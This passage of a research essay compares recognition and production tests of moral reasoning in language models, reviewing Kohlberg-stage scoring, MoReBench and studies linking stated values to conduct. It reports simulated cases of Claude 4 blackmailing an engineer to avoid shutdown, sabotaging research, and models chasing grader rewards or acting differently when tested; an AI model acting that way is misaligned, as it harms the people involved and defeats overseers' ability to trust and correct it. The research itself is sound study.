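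Both reasons have 28 words, and neither uses technical language. Trained scorers who don't know the intended stages would score every reason with the manual they will later use for the written answers. The researchers would replace any reason on which the scorers disagree. Both formats would then use the same definition of each stage.

In both formats, the model first gives a verdict on what the character should do. In the production format, it then writes its most important reason in about 30 words. In the recognition format, it sees the four reasons for its verdict and picks the most important. Each format yields one reason of similar length, so lower-ranked choices and long essays can't create a gap between the formats. The verdict comes first in both, so the model is equally able to make up a reason afterward.

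Four reasons can be listed in 24 orders, so the researchers could use every order. They would also ask for a written reason 24 times, using the same slight rewordings in both formats. Every question would start a new conversation, so the model could not reuse a reason from the list when it writes. In a separate run, the researchers could add "none of these" as an option to measure how often the model picks a reason only because the format requires a choice.

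Someone other than the scorers would then remove headings, bold type and any mention of being an AI from the written reasons. The scorers would receive these reasons in random order, mixed with ready-made reasons and with reasons written by people. At least two people would score each reason independently. The ready-made reasons serve as a check, because the scorers should give them the same stages as before.

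The common measure is the average stage:

format gap = average stage of chosen reasons − average stage of written reasons

People would have to take the same test, because we can't tell whether a model's gap between choosing and writing answers is human-like without knowing the gap in people on these dilemmas. Half should write first and half should choose first, to show how much people borrow from the listed answers when they write.

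### The experiment with invented numbers

All the results below are invented. On one dilemma, a model picks the Stage 5 reason in 13 of the 24 orders, the Stage 4 reason in six, the Stage 3 reason in three and the Stage 2 reason in two. The average stage of its choices is (13 × 5 + 6 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2) ÷ 24 = 4.25. Of its 24 written reasons, the scorers place 18 at Stage 5 and six at Stage 4, for an average of 4.75. The gap on this dilemma is 4.25 − 4.75 = −0.5, so the model scored half a stage higher when it wrote reasons than when it chose them.

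Some of the model's choices may have depended on the order of the reasons. Over all 24 orders, a model that always picked the first reason would average 3.5, and so on average would one that guessed. The researchers can estimate how often this happens with control questions that show a reworded version of one reason and ask which of the four means the same thing. A guess would be right a quarter of the time, so if the model gets 19 percent of these questions wrong, it is probably guessing on about 25 percent. The corrected average is:

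(observed average − 3.5 × guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate) = (4.25 − 0.875) ÷ 0.75 = 4.5

The correction shrinks the gap from −0.5 to −0.25. It assumes that the model guesses as often on the moral questions as on the control questions, which may not be true. Without any correction, though, a model that has trouble with multiple-choice questions could easily appear to have a reversed gap in its moral reasoning.

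The researchers would repeat this for all 36 dilemmas and average the gaps. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6 from one dilemma to another, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the average. Suppose the researchers decided in advance that a gap of less than a quarter of a stage is too small to matter, and that people in the same experiment have a gap of +0.5. Four invented models might then produce these results after correction for guessing:

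| Model | Average stage chosen | Average stage written | Gap | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 to +0.7 | Human-like gap |
| B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 to +0.2 | No meaningful gap |
| C | 4.2 | 4.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 to −0.4 | Reversed gap |
| D | 4.4 | 4.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 to 0.0 | Inconclusive |

Model D's gap could be too small to matter or as large as 0.4 of a stage, and the researchers would need more dilemmas to tell which. A model that averaged 4.9 in both formats would also be uninformative, because the scale ends at 5 and neither score could be much higher than the other. To avoid this, the researchers should include dilemmas on which models sometimes favor lower-stage reasons, as models did on the Prisoner and Webster dilemmas.

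If Model C's reversed gap holds up, two further tests could help explain it. The researchers could remove the word limit from the written answers. If the gap then grows, length is probably part of why models look so advanced when they write. They could also replace one of the ready-made reasons on the list with the model's own written reason from the same stage. If the model writes a Stage 5 reason but regularly chooses a Stage 4 one instead, it favors lower-stage reasons when it chooses. If it reliably picks its own reason, the gap probably came from how the researchers worded theirs.

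## Studies that compare models' answers with their conduct

Researchers can compare teenagers' test scores with their court records. Language models have no such records, so researchers must decide what counts as a model's conduct before they can check whether a test predicts it. Some of the measures they use are almost the same as the tests.

### What counts as conduct

Suppose a product fails its safety tests and a manager changes the results. A researcher can describe this to a model and ask whether it would report the manager or stay silent, or pose as an employee and ask for advice. A more realistic test is to give the model a simulated company email account, tell it to send the results to a regulator, and see what it sends. The most realistic evidence would be records of what the model did when real companies gave it such work.

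Many studies use the least realistic measure of conduct, a choice in a short written story, or vignette. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 90 dilemmas, such as whether to push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and treated the chosen option as the model's action. Nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm. But a model that picks "do not push" has only selected an option, as it would on a recognition test. If a recognition score predicts such choices, this may only be because the model answers two multiple-choice tests in a similar way.

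Advice is closer to real use, because people ask chatbots for advice and some follow it. However, advice about a dilemma is an open answer to a moral question, so it closely resembles a production test.

A model's actions in a simulated task can differ from its answers about how it would act. But the rate of misbehavior in a simulation does not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Researchers at Anthropic caution that they search for scenarios that produce interesting failures, often tailoring details to particular models, and that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

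Records of real use avoid that problem, but a model's conduct in them depends partly on what users ask for. They are also hard to study without a large laboratory's resources. None of the studies below compares test scores with such records.

A model that behaves well on one measure may behave badly on another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training meant to prevent harmful behavior consisted of chat conversations without tools. This had worked well enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But in simulated tasks where Claude 4 could act on its own, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

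### A moral questionnaire and advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the advice those models gave. The questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to five concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Half of its 30 items ask how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone was cruel. Answering these is much like rating items on the DIT, except that the considerations don't belong to stages. The other half ask whether the respondent agrees with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue."

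The models also gave advice on 227 dilemmas, each linked to one foundation. In one, Julia wonders whether to tell her colleagues about an event that her boss has deliberately kept secret from them. Advice to respect the boss's decision counts as support for the authority foundation. GPT-4o classified each piece of advice by the action it favored, and its labels matched human labels for 88 of 100 sampled answers. A model's advice score for a foundation is the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported that foundation.

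To test reliability, Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, so that a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" ran the other way. Reversing the order does not change the meaning of the question, but on average only 58 percent of the models' answers to the moral questionnaire stayed the same. The share ranged from 40 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 72 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Any change counted, even from "strongly agree" to "moderately agree," so the overall scores may have been steadier than the individual answers. When the researchers reworded the items instead, most models were about as consistent as people.

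The models' questionnaire scores did not predict their advice well. Jung and colleagues ranked the models on each measure, leaving out one that did not follow the instructions for giving advice. They describe the correlations between test scores and behavior as weakly positive at best, and sometimes negative. For example, a model that rated authority as very important was not much more likely than others to advise people to respect it.

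The study also covered questionnaires on sexism and racism, and scores on these had moderate to strong negative correlations with behavior. To measure racial bias, the researchers told models that the user was white or Black and asked them to recommend neighborhoods in a large American city. Larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but to show a bigger difference between the neighborhoods they suggested to white and Black users. Larger models may know more about which questionnaire answers are acceptable and also about which neighborhoods are prosperous. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, showed almost no racial difference in its recommendations, possibly because it chose neighborhoods nearly at random.

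The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.53. This agreement did not mean that the questionnaires predicted what models would do, although agreement between questionnaires is often used as evidence that they measure something real.

The evidence against the moral questionnaire is weaker than that against the other two. With 16 models, an observed correlation of zero would fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, a range that includes the correlations Stams and colleagues found for both formats in studies of delinquency. The models also gave fairly similar advice. Among 12 whose scores Jung and colleagues list, support for authority ranged only from 23 to 34 percent, a difference of six or seven dilemmas out of 60. If GPT-4o misjudged 12 percent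 of the answers, its roughly seven mistakes in 60 could easily change the models' order.

Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive subjects may trigger safeguards that ordinary requests do not. They also suggest that open-ended tests may reflect models' behavior better, but they did not compare an open-ended test with a separate measure of conduct.

### Questionnaires that reveal their purpose

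Song and colleagues' study of questionnaires and everyday replies helps explain why ratings might not predict behavior. The correlation between questionnaire answers and likely replies was only about 0.3 for values. For personality traits, it was 0.26 on one questionnaire and 0.11 on another.

Song and colleagues then asked the models which value or trait each item was meant to measure. The models identified this fairly well for questionnaire items, with average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83, but the average for the everyday replies was 0.09. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is easy to recognize as a measure of agreeableness, while it is much harder to tell what a researcher could learn from a reply to someone who wonders whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly movie outing with a friend.

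A model that recognizes what an item measures can give the answer that its training made most acceptable. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing four models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. On a standard questionnaire, the value being measured explained 42 percent of the variation in answers before this training and 61 percent after it. When the researchers reworded the items to disguise their purpose, the share stayed at about 45 percent. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that training affects answers more when an item's purpose is obvious.

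Disguising the items also brought the questionnaire results somewhat closer to the models' everyday replies. Disguised items could also be useful in recognition tests. For example, a researcher could write an item about what Heinz owes his wife and what the druggist can fairly demand, instead of asking directly whether a right to life outranks a right to property.

The questionnaires and the replies might measure different things. To check, Song and colleagues used data from people who had filled in short questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. The people's questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with. The comparison is imperfect, because people rated the replies while the researchers measured how likely models were to write them. Still, the result suggests that the weak relation in models is not entirely due to a poor choice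 of replies.

The researchers also told models to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone over 80 or someone on the political right. The models' questionnaire answers usually shifted in the same direction as the differences between real groups in a European survey. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.60 for the longer of two questionnaires on values and −0.03 for the models' replies. Students in the 1983 experiment by Emler, Renwick and Malone could likewise raise their P-scores by answering as a radical would. A model's questionnaire answers may be even easier to change without changing what it writes for users.

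The researchers also checked whether the models could plausibly have written the ready-made replies. They had each model generate ten replies to every request, then ranked these and the five ready-made ones by probability. The most probable ready-made reply typically came fourth out of 15, so the ready-made replies were fairly realistic.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Other researchers have compared what models say they value with what they choose in specific situations. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models how much they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power. They asked about each value in 132 settings, which combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In separate prompts, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. When the setting was health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini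 disagreed with social power but chose the action that expressed it.

Shen and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well models' answers matched their conduct. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average, 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo had the lowest, 0.18. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States but 0.47 for the Philippines, and several other models tended to score lower for African and Asian countries.

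These scores make the models seem more inconsistent than they were. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56, but its stated position conflicted with its chosen action in only 15.5 percent of about 7,400 comparisons. An F1 score leaves out matches in one of the two categories, which here seems to be the cases in which the model endorsed a value and also acted on it. Those cases were probably the large majority. The score is still informative, because a model that endorses nearly everything will be consistent most of the time without discriminating between values.

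Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, found a larger discrepancy. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write dilemmas for an AI system and selected 3,000 of them. In one, another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each dilemma offers two actions, and Claude identified the values that support each one. When a model chose an action, they counted a win for the values supporting it over the values supporting the other action. They used these wins to calculate a rating for each of 16 values, and called the method LitmusValues.

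GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also answered 1,200 direct questions about which of two values mattered more. The correlation between a model's stated ranking and the ranking from its choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers but first in their choices. With only 16 values, a correlation has to be at least about 0.5 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so the results suggest that the two rankings were unrelated rather than opposite.

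The models chose between ready-made options in both sets of questions, so answer format cannot explain this result. A more likely explanation is that one set named abstract values while the other described particular cases. The DIT falls between the two. Its items concern a specific story, but respondents say which considerations matter instead of choosing what to do in a series of situations. A recognition test with concrete options might therefore predict a model's choices better than the abstract questions did.

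### Choices as warnings of risky behavior

Chiu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's values could provide early warning of behavior such as deception or seeking power. For each value and each risky behavior, they calculated a relative risk:

relative risk = (probability of the behavior when the value is associated with the action) ÷ (probability of the behavior when it is not)

Suppose that 20 percent of actions associated with loyalty involve deception, compared with 10 percent of other actions. The relative risk is 2, which means deception is twice as common in actions associated with loyalty. A relative risk below 1 would mean it is less common.

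The calculation within the paper's own dilemmas is partly circular because Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified both the values behind each action and the risky behaviors it involved. Falsifying a report, for example, will rarely be associated with truthfulness and will nearly always count as deception. The relation between the two labels is therefore better evidence of how Claude described the actions than of whether a model's values predict what it will do elsewhere.

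The researchers also report that the values predicted risky behavior on HarmBench, a separate test of how models respond to harmful requests. This is stronger evidence because the behavior was not one of the choices used to measure the values. Even care, an apparently harmless value, helped predict risk. But models from the same developer usually share much of their training, which could affect both their choices in dilemmas and their responses to harmful requests, so the values could predict the behavior without causing it.

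Models might also choose differently if they had more than two options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the same dilemmas with a wider set of options, on the grounds that forced choices between two actions can distort the results. It cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models shifted from "protective" to "personal" values when they were no longer limited to two actions.

None of these comparisons can distinguish a model that fails to notice a moral problem from one that notices it and goes ahead anyway. A researcher could investigate this by showing a model the record of a task it had carried out and asking, in a new conversation, whether the agent acted rightly. If the model condemned blackmail it had committed, it evidently could judge the act correctly, but this ability did not prevent the act. Either a recognition test or a production test might then overestimate how well the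 model would behave. The record would have to include the task's routine emails and instructions, because removing them would point out to the model what mattered. Kilov and colleagues found with their cluttered stories that noticing what matters can be the harder part for models.

### Training models to give advice

Kutasov and colleagues changed how a model reasoned about dilemmas and then observed its conduct. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three simulated situations that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained versions of the model on different sets of examples and repeated the tests. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

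| Examples used in training | Approximate size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with more reasoning about ethics | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

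The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. In both sets of responses, the model resisted the temptation to misbehave, but those in the third row more often explained its ethical reasons, and they reduced misbehavior much more. They may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they described the situation, but the comparison is still better evidence that moral reasoning affects conduct than a correlation between two tests.

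In the advice examples, which differed much more from the tests, a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, without using tools. Typically, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Training on these examples was as effective as about 28 times as much training on situations like the tests.

The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior. Training on situations resembling the tests reduced misbehavior in those tests but did not improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such situations. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

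The comparable evidence for people is less encouraging. The programs that Heynen and colleagues reviewed improved young offenders' moral judgment but had almost no effect on reoffending. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can train a model on thousands of carefully written responses and immediately test it in simulations, while young offenders return to the same friends and neighborhoods. Misbehavior in a simulation is also easier to change than misbehavior in real use.

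Writing advice did little by itself to reduce misbehavior. Each response was produced in several steps, and in the last one Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, only slightly below the original 22 percent. The format was the same in both cases, so the content of the advice must have made the difference. A production test that gives high scores to any fluent answer would miss this difference, so a good scoring method would need to distinguish the rewritten advice from the first drafts.

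The experiment also does not show that production tests predict conduct better than recognition tests. To compare them, researchers could use the same dilemmas to train another copy of the model to choose the best advice from a list. They could then give every copy both kinds of moral reasoning test and see which test's scores more closely matched the copies' behavior in the simulations.

Another result suggests that testing Claude under its own name could be misleading. In one simulation, involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a different name. A company might give the model another name in its product, so researchers should check whether test scores and conduct stay the same when the name changes.

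### Models that learn to please a grader

A model can also do well on either kind of test because it has learned what graders reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, illustrate the general problem with a program that learned to play a video game. It earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, but no one could tell this from its success as long as the coin stayed there.

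The same difficulty arises when a grader rewards a language model for the behavior its developers want. To separate the grader's preferences from the developers', Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on documents written to teach them that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another. They then observed whose preferences the models followed. The versions came from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training, and those from later stages followed the grader's preferences more often.

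A model with this tendency could rank Stage 5 items highly on the DIT, or write an eloquent defense of Heinz's right to save his wife, because it expects a grader to approve. Switching from a recognition test to a production test would therefore not solve the problem, and neither score would indicate how the model would act when it did not expect to be graded. A simulated task would have the same weakness if the model recognized it as a test.

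Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to moral reasoning by teaching one copy of a model that graders prefer appeals to law and social order, and another that graders prefer appeals to universal principles. Both copies would then rank the same considerations and write answers to the same dilemmas. If their stages changed to match the supposed preferences, a high score would be at least partly a result of fitting answers to what the grader seems to prefer. The size of the change in each format would show whether ranking or writing is more vulnerable to this effect. Released models have usually had safety training, so their scores might change less than the experiment with o3 suggests.

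### Which format predicts better

In people, production tests have a modest advantage in predicting delinquency, but for models there is not yet a fair comparison. The studies of values and questionnaires mostly measured how well one closed-format test predicted something else:

| Study | Test | What counted as conduct | Did the test predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Rating moral considerations and statements | Open-ended advice | Weakly at best |
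| Song and colleagues | Rating descriptions of values and traits | Probability of ready-made replies | Weakly |
| Shen and colleagues | Rating values | Choice between two actions | Partly |
| Chiu and colleagues | Choosing between named values | Choice between two actions | No |
| Chiu and colleagues | Choosing between two actions | Responses to harmful requests | Yes, for many values |

These results are evidence against questionnaires that ask models about their values in the abstract. They are weaker evidence against recognition tests in general, because the most successful test in the table also used ready-made options, though these were actions in specific situations. None of these studies included the DIT, so they don't show how well a P-score would predict a model's conduct.

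Evidence that questionnaires predict conduct poorly does not show that production tests predict it well. In the study by Jung and colleagues, the conduct that the questionnaire failed to predict was itself an open answer. If researchers count advice as conduct, a production test on similar dilemmas will almost certainly predict it better than a questionnaire, because the test and the outcome are nearly the same task. The finding can equally be described as a disagreement between two formats, which leaves open which one better predicts what a model does when it can act.

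The training experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give the best reason to expect open answers to be informative about conduct, because teaching a model to give better advice improved its conduct. However, Kasat and colleagues describe moral decoupling, in which a model gives a principled justification for a less principled action, and the studies of faithfulness show that stated reasons can leave out what influenced an answer. For now, there is slightly better evidence that concrete choices predict conduct than that abstract ratings do, and it is unknown how well open answers scored by stage predict it.

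Testing more models would not easily settle the matter. Suppose the true correlations with conduct were the same as in the human studies, 0.40 for production tests and 0.29 for recognition tests, and the two tests correlated with each other at 0.5. Researchers would then need about 550 models for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two correlations with conduct. There are not that many independently trained models, and versions from one developer are not independent.

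Comparing many situations within one model would be more practical. In other areas, researchers have already used several formats with the same respondents. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), for example, describes experiments in which a total of 547 people answered a survey about risky activities, chose between certain and uncertain payments, and rated advice on dilemmas such as whether to change careers.

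For moral reasoning, researchers could write 600 situations, each as a short dilemma and as a simulated task. The model would choose a reason and an action for each dilemma in one conversation, write its own in another, and carry out the task in a third. The researchers could then see whether the chosen or the written answers better predicted where the model misbehaved. They would need a model that misbehaves reasonably often. At the 22 percent rate of the original Claude Sonnet 4, 600 tasks would produce about 132 failures, compared with about six at the 1 percent rate of the advice-trained version.

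## Adapting interview scoring to model answers

To find out whether a model's written answers predict what it does, researchers need scores they can trust. Kohlberg and Gibbs developed their scoring methods for people, whose answers are usually shorter, less eloquent, less coached and more consistent than those of language models.

### Where the human methods fail

Scoring systems for people often score an answer by its best reason. *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment* (Neveu, Salles and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in So-Moral, a virtual-reality test for adolescents. In one scene, a classmate asks for the answers to an exam. Participants say whether they would share them and why, and a scorer places the explanation at one of five levels adapted from Kohlberg's stages. One participant refused because the teacher was present, which alone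 would be level 1, and because good grades should come from studying. The answer scored 5, the highest level.

Scoring an answer by its highest-level reason, the rule also used in Gibbs's short form, favors respondents who list many reasons, as language models often do. If each reason independently has a 30 percent chance of reaching the top level, a respondent who gives six has an 88 percent chance of reaching it, without reasoning any better than one who gives a single reason.

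Eloquence is also weaker evidence of moral reasoning when it comes from a model. Few teenagers can explain how a society might justify its laws, so a clear explanation suggests that a teenager has thought about the question. A model can write one on request, along with an equally polished argument for the opposite view. It has probably also seen summaries of Kohlberg's stages with sample answers, and an interviewer would discard a person's interview after learning that they had studied the scoring manual.

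Finally, interview scoring relies on respondents having a fairly steady outlook. When people took Kohlberg's interview twice, a few weeks apart, their scores hardly changed relative to one another. Models can be less steady. In a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues, which MINT Lab summarizes, leading models' answers to different wordings of the same dilemma agreed only 60 to 80 percent of the time. Newer models may be more consistent, but one answer is still a poor basis for assigning a model a stage.

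### Machines as scorers

Trained people set the standard that a machine scorer has to meet. *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network*, a brain-imaging study that used two versions of the Moral Judgment Interview (MJI), reports reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.88 for two expert scorers who worked blind. *Sociomoral Reasoning Skills during Childhood* reports 0.89 for a children's version of So-Moral.

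Attempts to automate this work seem rare, and neither the MJI nor Gibbs's written test has a well-known automatic scorer. The closest example comes from So-Moral. Tato and Nkambou (2022), in *Infusing Expert Knowledge Into a Deep Neural Network Using Attention Mechanism*, trained a neural network to predict the level of young people's reasoning in an educational game. They added experts' knowledge to the network because neural networks tend to do badly on categories with few training examples. This would be a serious problem when scoring language models, because adolescents probably provide few examples of the highest levels, where most of the models' answers might belong.

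Results can depend heavily on the choice of machine scorer, as research on depression shows. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, created 880 raters by combining 11 open models with different prompts and scoring choices, then compared their ratings of 189 interviews with a standard questionnaire. On average, two randomly chosen raters that were both reasonably accurate disagreed about who screened positive for 40 percent of participants. Some raters flagged more people than others, but even those that flagged equal numbers disagreed about roughly one participant in five. A moral stage is probably no easier to identify than depression, so two judges could both pass an accuracy check and still assign different stages to many of the same answers.

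*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and machine ratings of models' behavior. For single responses, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and they improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. An LLM judge may therefore be good enough to compare two models but not to identify the stage a particular answer shows.

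Existing schemes for scoring model answers rarely break an answer into parts. Kasat and colleagues had each judge give the whole answer a main stage, a confidence score and a written explanation, with a second stage for borderline cases, so an answer that makes four different arguments still gets one main stage. Human experts also find stages harder to judge than some other qualities. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the experts' agreement was 0.80 on moral level but 0.988 on whether an answer was harmful.

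### How MoReBench works

Another approach is to drop stages and list what a good answer to each dilemma should contain. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) does this for 1,000 dilemmas. Some come from earlier collections about everyday life and decisions by AI systems, and others are based on ethics literature, debate cases and news. Language models rewrote many of the dilemmas to make them longer and harder. In 59 percent of the dilemmas, the model being tested advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide what to do itself.

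Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote the rubrics. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from −3, for a very harmful fault, to +3, for something essential. A second expert revised the list, and the research team then reviewed it. The experts were asked for criteria that would fit most good answers and did not depend on a particular moral theory. They wrote 23,018 criteria in all, covering whether an answer identifies what matters, reasons clearly, weighs considerations logically, helps with the decision and avoids harmful advice.

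One dilemma is about a research expedition in the Himalayas. Alex, a climber, has early signs of altitude sickness, but if the team turns back it will lose its only chance that season to collect valuable medical data. The rubric gives three points for a clear conclusion and two for noticing that Alex is the strongest climber. Recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague is a fault with a weight of −3. The score is the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

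score = 100 × (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

The total counts negative points as positive. For the Himalayan rubric, it is 51 points, including six for the two faults. An empty answer would avoid both faults and earn those six points, for a score of about 12 percent.

To choose a language model as judge, the MoReBench team had two experts decide whether answers to 100 dilemmas met each criterion. The team then compared models' decisions with those of one expert, chosen at random, using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies met and unmet criteria. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b scored 77 overall, slightly above the other expert's 75. GPT-5 did a little better but cost $156 to run, compared with $2 for GPT-oss-120b, so the team used the open model.

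The team also reports a kappa of 0.75 for the two experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This seems inconsistent with the macro-F1 of 0.75. When two graders say yes equally often, that macro-F1 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.50, and unequal rates cannot close the gap. If the true kappa is closer to 0.50, the judge matched a standard on which the experts agreed only moderately.

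### What MoReBench found

Models' final answers averaged 72 out of 100. They satisfied 85 percent of the criteria about harmful advice but only 65 percent of those about weighing considerations logically. The largest model in a family was often not the best, and scores had little relation to scores on mathematics, coding or general reasoning benchmarks.

The team put more emphasis on the models' thinking traces, which are the reasoning they produce before the final answer. The traces averaged 55. The text gives 41.5 percent as the average for logical criteria in these traces, and MINT Lab repeats that figure, but the results for individual models average 47.9 percent. The traces also aren't all of the same kind, because developers of closed models usually release only summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36 on its trace and 74 on its final answer, and the summary could easily have left out much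 of what the rubric covered.

In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the researchers told models which moral theory to apply. The thinking traces scored an average of about 65 for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but 58 for virtue ethics and 57 for a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. This kind of test is useful because researchers don't have to assume a theory is correct to check whether a model can follow it.

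Longer answers have more opportunities to meet criteria. The team therefore also reported a length-corrected score, which multiplies a model's score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters in its answers. For four of the models' final answers, the correction completely reverses the order:

| Model | Score | Average characters | Length-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.6 | 5,995 | 12.9 |
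| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 4,019 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.5 | 2,274 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 2,069 | 30.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ordinary score of all 14 models and the highest corrected one. The correction for length is too strong. An answer to the Himalayan dilemma that only stated a conclusion and avoided both faults would score 18. If it were 100 characters long, its corrected score would be 176, above the supposed maximum of 100. Setting the same answer length for every model would be fairer than dividing by length afterward.

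The team also asked philosophers to write essays of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas. Good essays scored higher than deliberately poor ones, and good essays that reached opposite conclusions scored about the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. These results suggest that the rubrics can detect quality without favoring one verdict. But if 0.53 means 53 out of 100, the good essays scored below every model's final answers. The printed formula doesn't match the description of the score, because it runs from −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.53 would mean that the essays satisfied about three-quarters of the rubric's weight, more than nearly all the models did. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions and word limit, and score their answers the same way.

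### Whether the rubrics were too strict

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. They had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the benchmark's criteria against the instruction that criteria should fit most good answers. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites for the criteria that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites. This process changed 44 percent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

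The same answers met criteria written by models 89 percent of the time and similar criteria written by people 81 percent of the time. The human versions often added a requirement, such as explaining how a consideration affected the overall argument. Some of these additions were probably arbitrary, but explaining how considerations fit together is an important part of moral reasoning. Removing such a requirement makes a rubric more general but easier to satisfy.

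Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can organize moral considerations well. It could equally mean that the new criteria no longer distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. Models did the rewriting, reviewing and scoring, so philosophers would need to check a sample of the new criteria to decide between these explanations.

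In another experiment, models wrote rubrics instead of answers. Their rubrics covered 81 to 89 percent of the weighted content of the human rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 54 to 72 percent. A model can evidently list considerations it leaves out when giving advice. But listing considerations is easier than deciding between them, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics do not adequately test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given.

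### Producing the right answer for the right reasons

In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a plan for better tests in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, describes the plan through an interview with co-author Joshua May. Haas and her colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). For example, a student who copies a correct proof performs well but may not be competent.

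The distinction matters because a competent model should also do well on cases that no one has tested. May and his co-authors argue that familiar questions cannot show whether a model would do so, since models have already seen those questions and commentary on them. They propose adversarial questions, designed so that a model that guesses what people want to hear will answer badly. One involves artificial insemination that makes a father his own child's half-brother. A model that reacts to the unusual family relationship might raise objections that do not apply.

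Passing an adversarial question is only weak evidence of competence, although failing one is evidence against it. Confirmatory tests check for the pattern that competence should produce, in which judgments change with the facts that matter and not with those that don't. For example, a lie to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects the secret of a surprise party, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should make no difference. If a model's judgments consistently follow this pattern, they are harder to explain as imitation.

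The plan also calls for repeating each scenario in different wordings and formats to measure how consistent the answers are. The remaining difficulty is that cultures disagree about which facts are relevant. The co-authors suggest that culturally specific tests may be needed. These would also be a sensible precaution for anyone using Kohlberg's stages.

### Scoring one answer step by step

Interview scoring can incorporate many of these ideas. Suppose a model gives this invented answer to the Heinz dilemma:

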